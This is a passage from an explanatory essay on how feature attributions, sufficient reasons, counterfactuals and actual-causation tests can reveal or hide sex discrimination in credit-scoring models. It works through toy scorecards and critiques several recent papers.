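One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The randomly chosen people also used 53 per cent of their limits on average, but only 54 per cent of them had paid late. When the applicant was compared with them, late payments were the leading reason, adding 1.87 to the log odds of default, while card borrowing subtracted 0.07. The similar people had all paid late but used only 27 per cent of their limits. When the applicant was compared with them, card borrowing was the leading reason, adding 1.14, and late payments added only 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

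They also studied 9,443 real borrowers with home equity credit, from a dataset released by the scoring company FICO. The data contain no lending decisions, so they set a pass mark that half the borrowers would meet. Late payments were the leading reason for 39 per cent of the resulting refusals, card and similar borrowing for 32 per cent, and the age of the credit file for 20 per cent. They do not report whether these shares change with a different comparison group, so the evidence that a third of leading reasons can change comes only from simulated applicants. The real data would have been a poor test of this anyway, because each run had only 45 to 76 borrowers who narrowly passed, and two selections of 30 would usually have shared many people.

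Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly choose a comparison profile with the best or nearly the best values, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for using accepted applicants close to the pass mark. A notice should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and comparing her with people who only just passed shows where she fell short.

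That argument is persuasive, and Bea's case adds to it. On the scorecard that uses sex, the only people who score exactly 60 are men with steady jobs, other debts and homes. Bea matches them in everything except sex, so compared with them, her sex gets −15 and every other feature gets 0. Compared with all applicants, half of them men, she gets −24 for debts and only −7.5 for sex. For the same applicant and scorecard, the choice of comparison group determines whether sex appears to be the whole explanation or a minor one.

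### Attributions that break or keep the links between features

To calculate v, the analyst has to fill in values for the hidden features. A link-breaking Shapley value, usually called "interventional", takes them from the whole comparison group, whatever the analyst has already revealed. A link-keeping Shapley value, usually called "observational", takes them only from people who share the revealed features.

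Suppose half the comparison group are men, and 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women own homes. Nothing else differs by sex, and jobs, debts and housing are unrelated to one another. Half the group still own homes, so the average score on the blind scorecard is still 63.

Sex is not an input to this scorecard, but the analyst can include it in the explanation as a fourth feature. With the links broken, revealing that Anna is a woman changes nothing, so her sex gets 0 and her housing keeps its −15.

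When the calculation keeps the correlations between the inputs, her sex helps predict whether she owns a home. If the analyst reveals her sex first, the expected rate of home ownership falls from 50 to 40 per cent, which lowers the expected score by 3 points. Revealing that she does not own a home then lowers it by another 12. If the analyst reveals housing first, the expected score falls by all 15 points, and revealing her sex then changes nothing.

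| Which is revealed first | Sex | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | −3 | −12 |
| Housing | 0 | −15 |
| Average | −1.5 | −13.5 |

So Anna's sex gets −1.5 even though the scorecard never receives it. The number reflects a difference between the women and men in the group, not a penalty in the scorecard. It is not the causal effect of her sex either, because it would be the same whether women in the town were paid too little to buy homes or the lender attracted more female tenants.

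Sudjianto and Burakov found a much larger effect of this kind. In their simulation, the risk of default depended directly on how much of an instalment loan a person still owed, and people under financial stress tended to owe more. They then removed the direct dependence, so that the amount owed no longer helped to predict default once the rest of the record was known. Among 200 refused applicants, the average link-keeping attribution for instalment debt fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, so about 90 per cent of the original attribution had come from the debt's association with other features.

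A lender that wants to show that sex was not an input should therefore use the link-breaking version. Link-keeping values are more useful for finding proxies, since they reflect associations between sex and the permitted features. But they cannot show whether housing acts as a proxy for sex in the model or merely differs between women and men.

Breaking the links requires the analyst to score people who may not exist. In the town where every man owns a home and no woman does, each resident gets the same score from both scorecards. If half the applicants there are men, the link-breaking version still assigns Anna's sex 0 on the blind scorecard and −7.5 on the one that uses sex, while the link-keeping version assigns −7.5 to sex and −7.5 to housing on both. The link-breaking version's results differ because it uses scores for female homeowners and male tenants, and the town has neither.

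A model trained on real data may give unreliable scores to combinations of features that were absent from that data. For this reason, Nair and colleagues suggest treating strongly correlated features as a single feature when dividing the gap. This is sensible for two measures of debt, but if sex were one of the merged features, the result would no longer show its separate share. For example, merging sex with housing would give Anna a single figure of −15 on either scorecard, using the group in which half the applicants are men and half own homes.

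### A zero produced by the comparison group

A link-breaking attribution to sex can be zero even when the model uses sex. On the scorecard that uses sex, if half the comparison group are men, the average for M is 0.5 and the attribution to Anna's sex is 15 × (0 − 0.5) = −7.5. If the group contains only women, the average is 0 and the attribution is also 0.

| | Blind scorecard, women and men | Sex-using scorecard, women and men | Sex-using scorecard, women only |
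|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Other debts | −24 | −24 | −24 |
| No home | −15 | −7.5 | −6 |
| Sex | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Total | −33 | −33 | −24 |

The zero in the last column is correct, because being a woman cannot explain why Anna scored lower than other women, who average 54. But an applicant shown only the zeros in the first and last columns could not tell which came from the scorecard that gives men extra points.

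A lender using Sudjianto and Burakov's method of choosing similar people might end up with a comparison group of women without intending to hide anything. Their example applicant had paid late, so the method selected others who had paid late, and the attribution for late payments fell from 1.87 to 0.61. If a model's trees split applicants by sex, the same method would tend to match women with women, and the attribution for sex would shrink because the model relied on sex.

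An auditor can prevent this by always comparing women with men. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a version of this for job applications. For each protected attribute, the auditor uses the group with the higher success rate as the baseline. On the scorecard that uses sex, Anna's sex would get −15, the full difference between a woman and a man, instead of −7.5.

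A good reason for this choice is that, on a plain scorecard, any penalty for women will show up when the baseline is men. The paper gives a weaker reason, that an average baseline could produce a non-zero result for a decision that used no protected information. This can't happen with link-breaking attributions on a fixed scorecard, because if the scorecard ignores sex, Anna's sex gets zero whichever group she is compared with.

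Another difficulty is that this audit explains a simple linear model fitted to the system's scores rather than the system itself. Suppose an auditor fitted such a model to the blind scorecard's results using jobs, debts and sex, but left out housing. The model would give men an extra 30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 6 points, because men own more homes. The audit would then show a penalty for women that the scorecard does not contain.

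### Models that agree on the decision but not on the reasons

Two lenders can refuse the same applicant and honestly give different reasons, because their models reached the refusal differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares logistic regression and four kinds of tree-based model, trained on 24 datasets from finance, health care, criminal justice and other fields. It considers only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same outcome, about 68 per cent of the total, and ranks the features by their Shapley attributions. In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 pairs of rankings compared, the rank correlation was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

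The "same outcome" here means the same label, such as repay or default, not the same score. Two of a lender's models might give an applicant 61 and 95 points and still count as having the same outcome, since both would accept her. Their explanations may therefore differ partly because they rate her risk differently.

Tree-based models agreed more with one another (average correlation 0.68) than with logistic regression (0.42). Thackshanaramana attributes this to the kind of model, since trees can represent interactions between features and a linear model cannot. In a further experiment, XGBoost, a tree-based model, was trained on the same data with different random seeds. The rankings matched perfectly, which Thackshanaramana takes as evidence that chance in training plays no part. This is weak evidence, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the different seeds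 probably produced the same model each time. Among pairs of neural networks, where training does involve chance, 34.4 per cent of the rankings disagreed substantially.

The study examined 200 people from the Adult census data for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same income prediction. The three highest-ranked features were typically years of education, sex and age for logistic regression, and marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost. But the values of "relationship" include husband and wife, which reveal a person's sex. An auditor who looked only for the word "sex" among the top three features would flag logistic regression and pass XGBoost, even though both lists contained information about sex.

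*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. The proof, which has been checked by computer, assumes only that some equally good models rank the correlated features differently. In the town where home ownership and sex coincide, a scorecard could give 30 points for owning a home, 30 for being a man or 15 for each, and each resident would get the same score under all three. A faithful ranking would place housing above sex for the first scorecard, below it for the second and level with it for the third.

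For Anna, only the model used to refuse her matters. If her lender used the blind scorecard, that scorecard does not become discriminatory because another would have produced the same scores by using sex. But the lender must calculate the attributions from the model it used, because a zero from a substitute model is not evidence about the original, even if the two have agreed on every decision so far.

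### Reasons that do not make the list

Most applicants never see a full set of attributions. The CFPB's commentary does not fix the number of reasons in a notice, but it describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant. It also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. A feature can therefore be left out because it ranked fifth, and a model with hundreds of inputs may have many such features. A low-ranked feature can still make a difference. If an applicant is one point short of the pass mark, a two-point penalty for being a woman decides her case, even if her debts took off 40 points.

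Shapley values can also lower an important feature's rank by splitting its effect with another feature. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy card borrowing add 4 to the log odds of default together, but nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. When an applicant with all four problems is compared with an accepted applicant who has none, the Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the card borrowing. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either the short history or the card borrowing would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed problem.

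Suppose the model penalised heavy card borrowing only in women. Sex would then take the place of the short credit history in this example, and would be assigned 2 and left off the notice, even though treating the applicant as a man would remove the largest penalty in her record.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone is not always better. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, an applicant with both is still penalized after correcting only one. Each problem would then appear to have no effect.

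### Can a feature matter and still get exactly zero?

A Shapley value can be exactly zero even when the comparison group is balanced and the lender reports every attribution. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* for models that sort cases into classes, such as accept and refuse. They assume that every feature is yes-or-no and that all combinations of features are equally likely. They calculate attributions from the decision, coded as 1 or 0, rather than from an underlying score.

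Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of an applicant's features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. They found relevant features with a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features with nonzero values.

The first example rule in Huang and Marques-Silva's paper has the form "if x₁, then x₂ decides; otherwise x₃ decides". It can be turned into a strange lending policy that accepts a woman if she has no other debts and a man if he owns a home. This lender applies a different test to each sex, yet when it refuses Anna, who has debts and no home, the Shapley value of her sex is exactly zero under the paper's assumptions.

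The zero comes from two effects that cancel out. With nothing revealed, the chance of acceptance is 50 per cent.

| Already revealed | Chance of acceptance before revealing sex | After revealing that she is a woman | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1/3 |
| Other debts | 25% | 0% | −25 points | 1/6 |
| No home | 25% | 50% | +25 points | 1/6 |
| Other debts and no home | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1/3 |

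Once the analyst knows about Anna's debts, learning that she is a woman rules out acceptance. If the analyst knows only that she has no home, learning that she is a woman makes acceptance more likely, because the lender does not count the lack of a home against women. The two changes are equal in size and weight.

Anna's zero for sex is no evidence that the lender ignores sex. The zero is fair in one sense, since the lender would also have refused a man with Anna's record. But being a woman with debts was sufficient for the refusal, so her sex is part of a sufficient reason. Sex also changes the decision for other applicants, such as Bea, who has debts and a home. The lender would refuse her but accept a man with the same record.

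The opposite result, a non-zero value for an irrelevant feature, is less damaging. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that such values mislead because an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep a prediction or to change it. Anna's steady job is irrelevant in this sense on the blind scorecard. Her debts and lack of a home are enough for a refusal whether or not she has a job. But the job earned her 30 points, and its attribution of +6 correctly describes how her score compares with the average. The attribution need not agree with the sufficient reason, because it explains her score rather than the decision.

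Both results are consistent with the axioms. The axioms require a zero for a feature with no effect on v, but Anna's job does affect v. They also allow a feature that affects v to get a zero, so a lender cannot use a zero as proof that a feature has no effect.

The software may also calculate the wrong number. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for many models, so analysts often use approximations. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the popular program SHAP with exact values on models small enough to calculate both. The values essentially never matched, and the rankings almost never did. The comparison used the same assumption that all combinations are equally likely, which is not true of real applicants, so it does not give an error rate for credit models. But it does mean that a zero in a report may not be zero in the exact calculation.

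*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on what anyone can infer from attributions. It covers methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the whole gap, and linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For "moderately rich" classes of model, a condition that neural networks easily meet, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves.

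Some attributions are still useful. If an auditor knows that a lender uses a plain scorecard, they can work out from an attribution of −7.5 for a woman, measured against a group that is half men, that men get 15 extra points. A link-breaking attribution of zero against the same group would show that men get no extra points. The theorem matters when the auditor does not know the form of the model, or knows only that it is complex.

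Bilodeau and colleagues add that, once the question is defined exactly, running the model repeatedly can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. An auditor with access to the model can find out whether it would have treated Anna differently as a man by changing her recorded sex and running the model again.

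## Would the decision have been the same for a man, and does that settle the matter?

A refused applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how many points each feature took off her score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her record that would have reversed the decision, for example "had you owned a home, we would have accepted you". In the flip test, an auditor applies the same idea to sex by changing only the applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the decision changes.

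Anna's refusal passes the flip test on both scorecards, although one of them gives men extra points.

### What would have reversed the refusal?

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, credits a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell with introducing counterfactual explanations to research on explaining machine learning. These explanations are simpler to produce than attributions because the analyst edits the record and runs the model again, without having to choose a comparison group or divide a gap in the score among features. The European court suggested an explanation of this kind in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

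| Change to the record | Anna, blind scorecard | Anna, sex-using scorecard | Bea, sex-using scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, refuse | 30, refuse | 45, refuse |
| No other debts | 70, accept | 70, accept | 85, accept |
| Owns a home | 60, accept | 45, refuse | 45, refuse (she already does) |
| Man | 30, refuse | 45, refuse | 60, accept |
| Man who owns a home | 60, accept | 60, accept | 60, accept |

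Under the scorecard that uses sex, the lender could truthfully tell Bea that it would have accepted her if she were a man. That would prove that her sex mattered, because nothing else in her record changes. The lender could also truthfully say that it would have accepted her without her other debts. This explanation would be accurate and give her useful advice, but it would not reveal the penalty for being a woman. A counterfactual explanation can therefore be evidence of bias if it names sex, but leaving sex out is not evidence that the lender ignored it.

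An explanation that includes sex is evidence that the scorecard uses sex only if every change it lists is necessary. On either scorecard, Anna would have got the loan if she had been a man who owned a home. Owning a home would have been enough on the blind scorecard, so including sex in the explanation doesn't show that sex mattered. On the sex-using scorecard, both changes were necessary, which shows that it uses sex.

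A lender can usually choose among several true counterfactuals, and it may have good reasons to choose one that doesn't mention sex. If its software looks only for changes that an applicant could realistically make, it will never suggest being a man. Anna could ask whether owning a home would have been enough. The answer is yes on the blind scorecard and no on the one that uses sex. Even so, a no answer would not prove that sex counted, because she would also have been refused, even with a home, on a scorecard that gave 15 points for a home and none for being a man.

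Counterfactuals can also be ambiguous. Beckers gives the example of a lender that accepts anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. One applicant earns 75,000 and has savings of 25,000, which leaves them 25,000 short. With the same savings, they would have needed an income of just over 100,000. But in this example savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30 per cent of income, so a higher income would also have meant higher savings. Allowing for that, an income of just over 85,000 would have been enough.

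Beckers distinguishes three ways to read "had this been different": hold everything else fixed, let everything else change in response, or hold only some chosen facts fixed. The flip test uses the first reading, so it compares Anna with a man who has the same job and debts and also owns no home, even if she would have owned one as a man.

### Sufficient reasons

Anna's refusal passes the flip test because her debts and lack of a home were enough for a refusal whatever her sex. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) studies such combinations in models that make yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no features. It calls them sufficient reasons, the minimal sets introduced earlier, which would no longer fix the decision if any feature were dropped.

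On the sex-using scorecard, Anna's refusal has two sufficient reasons:

- **Debts and no home.** Even with a steady job, a man with these features scores only 30 + 15 = 45.
- **Debts and being a woman.** Even with a steady job and a home, she scores only 30 + 15 = 45.

Debts alone are not sufficient, because a man with debts, a steady job and a home scores 60. Bea owns a home, so her only sufficient reason is "debts and being a woman". On the blind scorecard, Anna's only sufficient reason is "debts and no home".

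Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. When sex is the only protected feature, this definition is the flip test. They call a model biased if it would make a biased decision about at least one possible applicant. Two of their theorems connect these definitions to sufficient reasons.

By their Theorem 4, a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Suppose one of the reasons does not contain sex. Changing the applicant's sex leaves that reason in place, so the decision stays the same and is not biased. Now suppose the decision is not biased. The applicant's other features then determine it whatever her sex is. Discarding unnecessary features until only a minimal set remains gives a sufficient reason without sex. So if every sufficient reason contains sex, the decision must be biased.

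Anna has a sufficient reason without sex, so her refusal is unbiased in this sense. Bea does not, so hers is biased.

By Theorem 5, a model as a whole is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason containing a protected feature. One direction follows from Theorem 4, because a biased model makes at least one biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature.

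Anna's case shows the other direction. "Debts and being a woman" is one of her sufficient reasons, so the lender refuses every woman with debts. Because the reason is minimal, debts alone do not guarantee a refusal, so the lender must accept some possible applicant with debts. That applicant has to be a man, and the lender would refuse him if his recorded sex were changed to female. The model therefore treats two applicants differently when only their sex differs. On this scorecard, they are Bea and a man who, like her, has a steady job, debts and a home.

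An auditor can therefore use an unbiased decision to prove that the model behind it is biased. The scorecard that uses sex refuses women with any of six different records. Each of these refusals has a sufficient reason that includes sex, either "debts and being a woman" or "no steady job and being a woman". But the lender would accept a man with the same record in only two of the six cases. An auditor who knew every sufficient reason could show that the scorecard is biased from any refused woman's case, while an auditor using the flip test on decisions would need a woman with one of those two records.

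### Which reason does the applicant receive?

A single sufficient reason may not be enough to settle the matter. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) describes a simple procedure for finding one. The analyst starts with all of the applicant's features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back only if the remaining features no longer fix the decision.

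The explanation can depend on the order in which the analyst tries to drop facts from it. If the analyst tries Anna's job, debts, housing and sex in that order, he or she drops her job, keeps her debts, drops her housing because debts and being a woman are enough for the decision, and keeps her sex. Trying her sex before her housing would mean dropping her sex and keeping her housing. The same lender, using the same scorecard and software, could therefore give her either "debts and being a woman" or "debts and no home" as the explanation.

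Trying sex before any other feature is the same as the flip test, because the other features are all still in place. A lender that does this will mention sex only when the flip test fails, so it will give Bea a reason that includes her sex and Anna one that does not.

Darwiche and Hirth avoid relying on one reason by computing the "complete reason", a formula that covers every sufficient reason. Some models, including certain neural networks, can be converted into a logical circuit that makes the same decisions. If the circuit has a suitable form, their algorithm finds the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size, even if the number of reasons is enormous. Anna's complete reason is "debts, and either no home or being a woman". If an auditor has that formula, the order in which someone tested the features no longer matters.

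Darwiche and Hirth also hold that a decision is made "because" of a set of features only if that set is its sole sufficient reason. "We refused you because you have debts and no home" is therefore correct on the blind scorecard but incomplete on the sex-using one. The lender could still write, "We would have refused you even if you were a man, because you have debts and no home." That sentence meets their definition on either scorecard, since debts and no home would be the only sufficient reason for refusing a man with Anna's record.

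One might defend leaving out "debts and being a woman" if that combination explained few refusals. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proposes measures that can test this. It defines a factor's sufficiency as the share of people with that factor who get the decision, and its necessity as the share of people with the decision who have the factor.

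Half of the earlier comparison group are men. If none of the recorded facts are related to one another, the scorecard that uses sex refuses 41 per cent of the group. Each of Anna's two reasons always leads to a refusal, so each has a sufficiency of 1. Each also applies to 20 per cent of the group, or about 49 per cent of those refused. The reason that leaves out sex therefore scores no better than the other on these measures. Watson and colleagues let users rank explanations by their own preferences, so a lender could still put that reason first.

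### Models that agree on every real applicant

Darwiche and Hirth's definition of a biased model covers every possible combination of features, including combinations that no applicant has. Sonna and Grastien prove that, under this definition, two models can make the same decision about every real applicant even though one is biased and the other is not (Theorem 5). They assume that, in some circumstances, an applicant's sex can be inferred from another feature using known facts about the population.

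The proof starts with any unbiased model and a real applicant whose sex follows from her other features, so no man with those features can exist. The analyst changes only the model's decision about this impossible man. The new model is biased because it gives different decisions for two records that differ only in sex, but its decisions about real applicants are unchanged.

The hypothetical town where every man owns a home and no woman does is an example, as these five kinds of resident show.

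| Resident | Blind scorecard | Sex-using scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, no home, steady job, debts (Anna) | 30, refuse | 30, refuse |
| Woman, no home, no steady job, no debts | 40, refuse | 40, refuse |
| Woman, no home, steady job, no debts | 70, accept | 70, accept |
| Man, home, no steady job, debts | 30, refuse | 30, refuse |
| Man, home, steady job, debts | 60, accept | 60, accept |

The scorecards also give the same result for every other resident. Their results differ only for women who own homes, such as Bea, and no such women live in the town. Any flip test there therefore compares a resident with someone who could not live in the town.

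An auditor who had only the lender's past decisions could not tell which scorecard it used, however many decisions there were. An auditor who could submit invented records could tell by submitting only Bea's. That is a good reason to test models on invented applicants, even though a model's scores for unfamiliar combinations may be unreliable. The test is meant to find out how the model uses sex, not to predict whether Bea would repay.

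Sonna and Grastien instead argue that the usual definition of bias is inadequate if it can classify one model as biased and another as unbiased when both treat all real people alike. Under their definition, a decision is biased if each of its explanations either names the protected attribute or fits real people of only one group. In the town, "debts and no home" fits only women, so Anna's refusal is biased on both scorecards.

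This definition detects proxies that the flip test misses. But it does not distinguish a lender that scores sex from one that scores housing, a distinction central to disparate treatment in US law. It also leaves out whether the lender had a good reason to score housing. And applying it requires knowing which combinations of features real people can have, which is hard to learn from a small or badly labelled dataset.

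Their own example has this problem. They reduced the German Credit data to ten yes-or-no features and trained a small neural network on it. The network rated a man they call Yahya a good credit risk. The explanation for this rating listed his age, savings, loan duration, marital status (single) and purpose (buying a car), but not his sex. However, they found no single woman borrowing for a car in the data, so the explanation fitted only men. They conclude that Yahya got his good rating "primarily due to his gender".

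That conclusion is too strong even if the data are right, because an explanation can fit only men even when being male did not help them. The data are probably wrong as well. Sonna and Grastien do not say which table they used to interpret the dataset's codes for sex and marital status, but the faulty old table would by itself produce their finding. It includes a code for single women that no applicant in the file has, so under that table the data contain no single women, whether buying a car or anything else.

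In the corrected table, the supposedly single men are married or widowed. They are still men, so Yahya's explanation could still fit only men. But this would be because one attribute in the original file recorded both his sex and marital status, not because single women in southern Germany did not borrow money for cars. Sonna and Grastien's appendix includes an explanation for Hawa, a single woman borrowing for a car, who could not exist if their finding were true.

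They nevertheless judge the decision about Yahya fair. The network gives the same good rating to women who are not single and who match him in age, savings and loan duration, and the paper treats these women as his counterparts. The verdict depends largely on that choice, so an analyst who chose other counterparts could reach a different one.

### A bank that checks credit only for men

Another limit of the flip test has nothing to do with impossible applicants. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit of men and refuses women without a check. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and gets turned down. The bank follows three rules:

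- checked = man
- failed = checked and bad credit
- loan = man and not failed

If an auditor changes Alice's sex and reapplies the bank's rules, the bank checks her credit, finds it bad and refuses her. If the auditor changes her credit instead, the bank still refuses her without checking it. Changing either one alone makes no difference to the decision. Changing both would have got her the loan, but this test treats her sex and her credit as equally responsible, although the bank never checked her credit when it actually refused her.

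Urbaniak and colleagues reach a different answer using the theory of actual causation, which asks what helped to bring about a particular outcome. They use the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition, which says that a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if changing those facts, while keeping some others as they actually were, would change the outcome. No smaller part of the set may meet the same condition.

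The fact to hold fixed in Alice's case is that she did not fail a credit check.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Nothing | Refused, after failing a check |
| Credit | Nothing | Refused without a check |
| Sex | She did not fail a check | Loan |
| Credit | She did not fail a check | Refused without a check |

If we hold that fact fixed and change her sex, she gets the loan, so her sex is an actual cause of the refusal. Her credit is not an actual cause, because changing it alone never gets her the loan, whichever facts we hold fixed.

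Holding this fact fixed stops another cause from taking over when Alice's sex is changed. Urbaniak and colleagues compare the case to that of a man, Jim, whom someone stabs and someone else poisons. The stabbing kills him before the poison can work, but without the stabbing, the poison would have killed him. To show that the stabbing was the cause, the test has to keep the poison from killing him once the stabbing is removed. Similarly, a failed credit check would have taken over as the cause if Alice had been a man, but it played no part in what happened to her.

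The test does require an odd scenario that the bank's rules make impossible, in which the bank checks a man with bad credit and he does not fail. The scenario is meant to separate the route by which sex led directly to the refusal from another route that the bank never used, not to predict how the bank would treat anyone. Urbaniak and colleagues also support the verdict without this scenario, by tracing how the refusal came about. Alice's sex led to it directly, while her credit could have mattered only through a failed check, which did not occur.

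### Dividing the blame between sex and credit

Shapley values give a less definite answer. Suppose the bank lends only to men with good credit. If half the applicants are men, half have good credit, and sex and credit are unrelated, it accepts 25 per cent of applicants. Revealing either that Alice is a woman or that she has bad credit reduces her chance to zero, and revealing the other fact then changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each fact −12.5 percentage points. This describes the rule fairly, since a loan requires both conditions, but it gives half the blame to a fact the bank did not look at.

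Urbaniak and colleagues also study a version of the bank with some chance in it. It checks 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and refuses everyone it does not check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5 per cent of the time, while women who pass are turned down 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a loan is then:

| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0% | 18% |
| Man | 4.5% | 90% |

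Here the Shapley value attributes 17.4 percentage points of Alice's refusal to her credit and 10.7 to her sex. The average individual effects also rank credit above sex. Good credit would have raised a woman's chance of approval from 0 to 18 per cent, while being a man would have raised the chance of someone with bad credit only to 4.5 per cent.

Their alternative is a score that measures actual causation by degree. To score Alice's sex, a computer repeatedly simulates the bank. In each run it changes her sex, sometimes together with her credit, and sometimes holds fixed whether she failed a check. It compares the result with a run that has the same chance events but her actual features. The score rises with the share of runs in which the change turns a refusal into a loan.

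Her sex scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If the simulation never holds the failed check fixed, credit scores higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.210 for sex. These published totals double-count the chance of selecting a feature, contrary to the paper's formal definition. Counting it once would multiply all four scores by 1.5 and leave both rankings unchanged.

The score can distinguish between people in a way the Shapley value does not. For Bob, a man with bad credit, being a man scores only 0.019, because his credit was the main reason for his refusal. His Shapley value for sex is as large as Alice's but has the opposite sign, because being a man improved his chances and being a woman reduced hers. Urbaniak and colleagues count the matching sizes as a failure of the Shapley value, but they leave out the sign, which is informative.

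A positive score doesn't prove that a feature was a cause. For the simpler bank, which never checks women, the same calculation gives Alice's sex 0.5 and her credit 0.33 when the chance of selection counts once. The 0.33 comes entirely from runs in which her sex changes too, so her credit gets zero if the computer changes only one feature at a time. Urbaniak and colleagues let the analyst decide how many features to change together, and recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same under a different choice. For a claim about sex discrimination, a lender should report the scores from changing features one at a time and from changing several together.

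The method also requires a complete causal model, with an equation for every step and a probability for every chance event. Different equations can fit the same records equally well, so data alone may not determine which are right. This matters less if the question is only about the lender's own procedure, because the lender wrote the rules and can disclose them. It is much harder to write equations for how an applicant came to have her job, debts and housing.

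Actual causes are also harder to find in larger models. In a test with an hour of computing time, an exact search became impossible at about 17 variables. A simplified version of the sampling method could handle at least 73 variables, and identified causes correctly more than 85 per cent of the time with up to about 60. A credit model with hundreds of inputs would be much larger than those tested.

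### Does the answer depend on how the model is drawn?

Beckers gives an example in which the flip test fails to detect bias against any applicant. Two reviewers, Billy and Cindy, decide whether to hire an applicant, and either can reject. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who is not. Changing whether an applicant is religious never changes the outcome, because the other reviewer then rejects them. Yet when Billy rejects a religious applicant, religion is plainly the cause, because the applicant would get the job offer if they were not religious and Cindy's decision not to reject stayed fixed.

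Sufficient reasons do not help here either. The two reviewers together reject everybody, so no feature is needed to determine the decision, and the process counts as unbiased under Darwiche and Hirth's definition. Seeing what happened requires a model that includes both reviewers. Beckers therefore proposes judging fairness by whether a protected attribute is an actual cause of some outcome by an unfair route, rather than by whether changing the attribute would change the outcome.

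A critic could object that the verdict depends on which variables the analyst chooses to include. Religion has no effect in a model that records only religion and the final decision, but it causes every rejection once the reviewers are added to the model.

Alice's case is even more sensitive. Suppose that the analyst replaces "failed a check" with "passed a check" and writes the bank's rules like this:

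- checked = man
- passed = checked and good credit
- loan = passed

The bank makes the same decisions whether its policy is to refuse people who have failed a check or to accept people who have passed one. But under the second version, Alice's sex is no longer an actual cause by itself, only part of a joint cause with her credit. She did not pass a check, and if that fact stays fixed, changing her sex does not get her the loan. If it can change, she is still refused, because her credit makes her fail the check. Urbaniak and colleagues describe the policy as a requirement to pass, which fits the second version at least as well as the first, which they use.

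This is a serious objection to inferring a cause from the equations alone, but it is less serious if there is independent evidence of what the bank did. However the analyst writes the rules, the bank either opened Alice's credit file or did not, and its records may show which.

Among applicants with a steady job and other debts, the sex-using scorecard accepts only men who own homes. This is the bank's rule with home ownership in place of good credit, and Anna, a woman who does not own a home, is in Alice's position. If the lender's staff applied the rule in two steps, refusing women with debts immediately and looking at housing only for men, their decisions would match the scorecard's, and Anna's sufficient reasons would be the same. But nobody would have looked at her housing, and the argument about Alice would support the conclusion that Anna's sex was an actual cause of her refusal.

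The scorecard has no such steps, since it adds all the points at once. Beckers proves that if no input affects another, holding some of them fixed makes no difference to a counterfactual test. Under Halpern's definition, Anna's sex is then only part of a joint cause with her lack of a home, because she would have got the loan if she had been a man with a home, but neither change alone would have been enough. Her debts are a cause by themselves, since she would have got the loan without them.

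Under Beckers's own definition, however, Anna's sex was an actual cause of her refusal, even though the lender would have refused a man with the same record. When no input affects another, a feature is an actual cause under this definition exactly when it belongs to a sufficient reason, and Anna's sex belongs to the sufficient reason "debts and being a woman". Sex was likewise an actual cause of refusal for all six kinds of women whom the sex-using scorecard refuses.

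The definitions differ on what "cause" means, not on how the scorecard works. If the lender's records show that staff stopped reading once they saw that Anna was a woman with debts, her sex played a part in the decision and her housing did not. If a computer added up the points, Anna missed the pass mark by 30 points, 15 of which she would have received for being a man.

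## Can sex affect the decision through employment, debts or housing?

The flip test keeps Anna's housing the same, so it cannot show whether she would have owned a home and got the loan on the blind scorecard if she had been a man. To judge that, an analyst needs to know how people in her town come to own homes.

### How a causal model works

A causal model for the blind scorecard needs only two equations:

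- H = h(M, U)
- score = 30E + 40D + 30H

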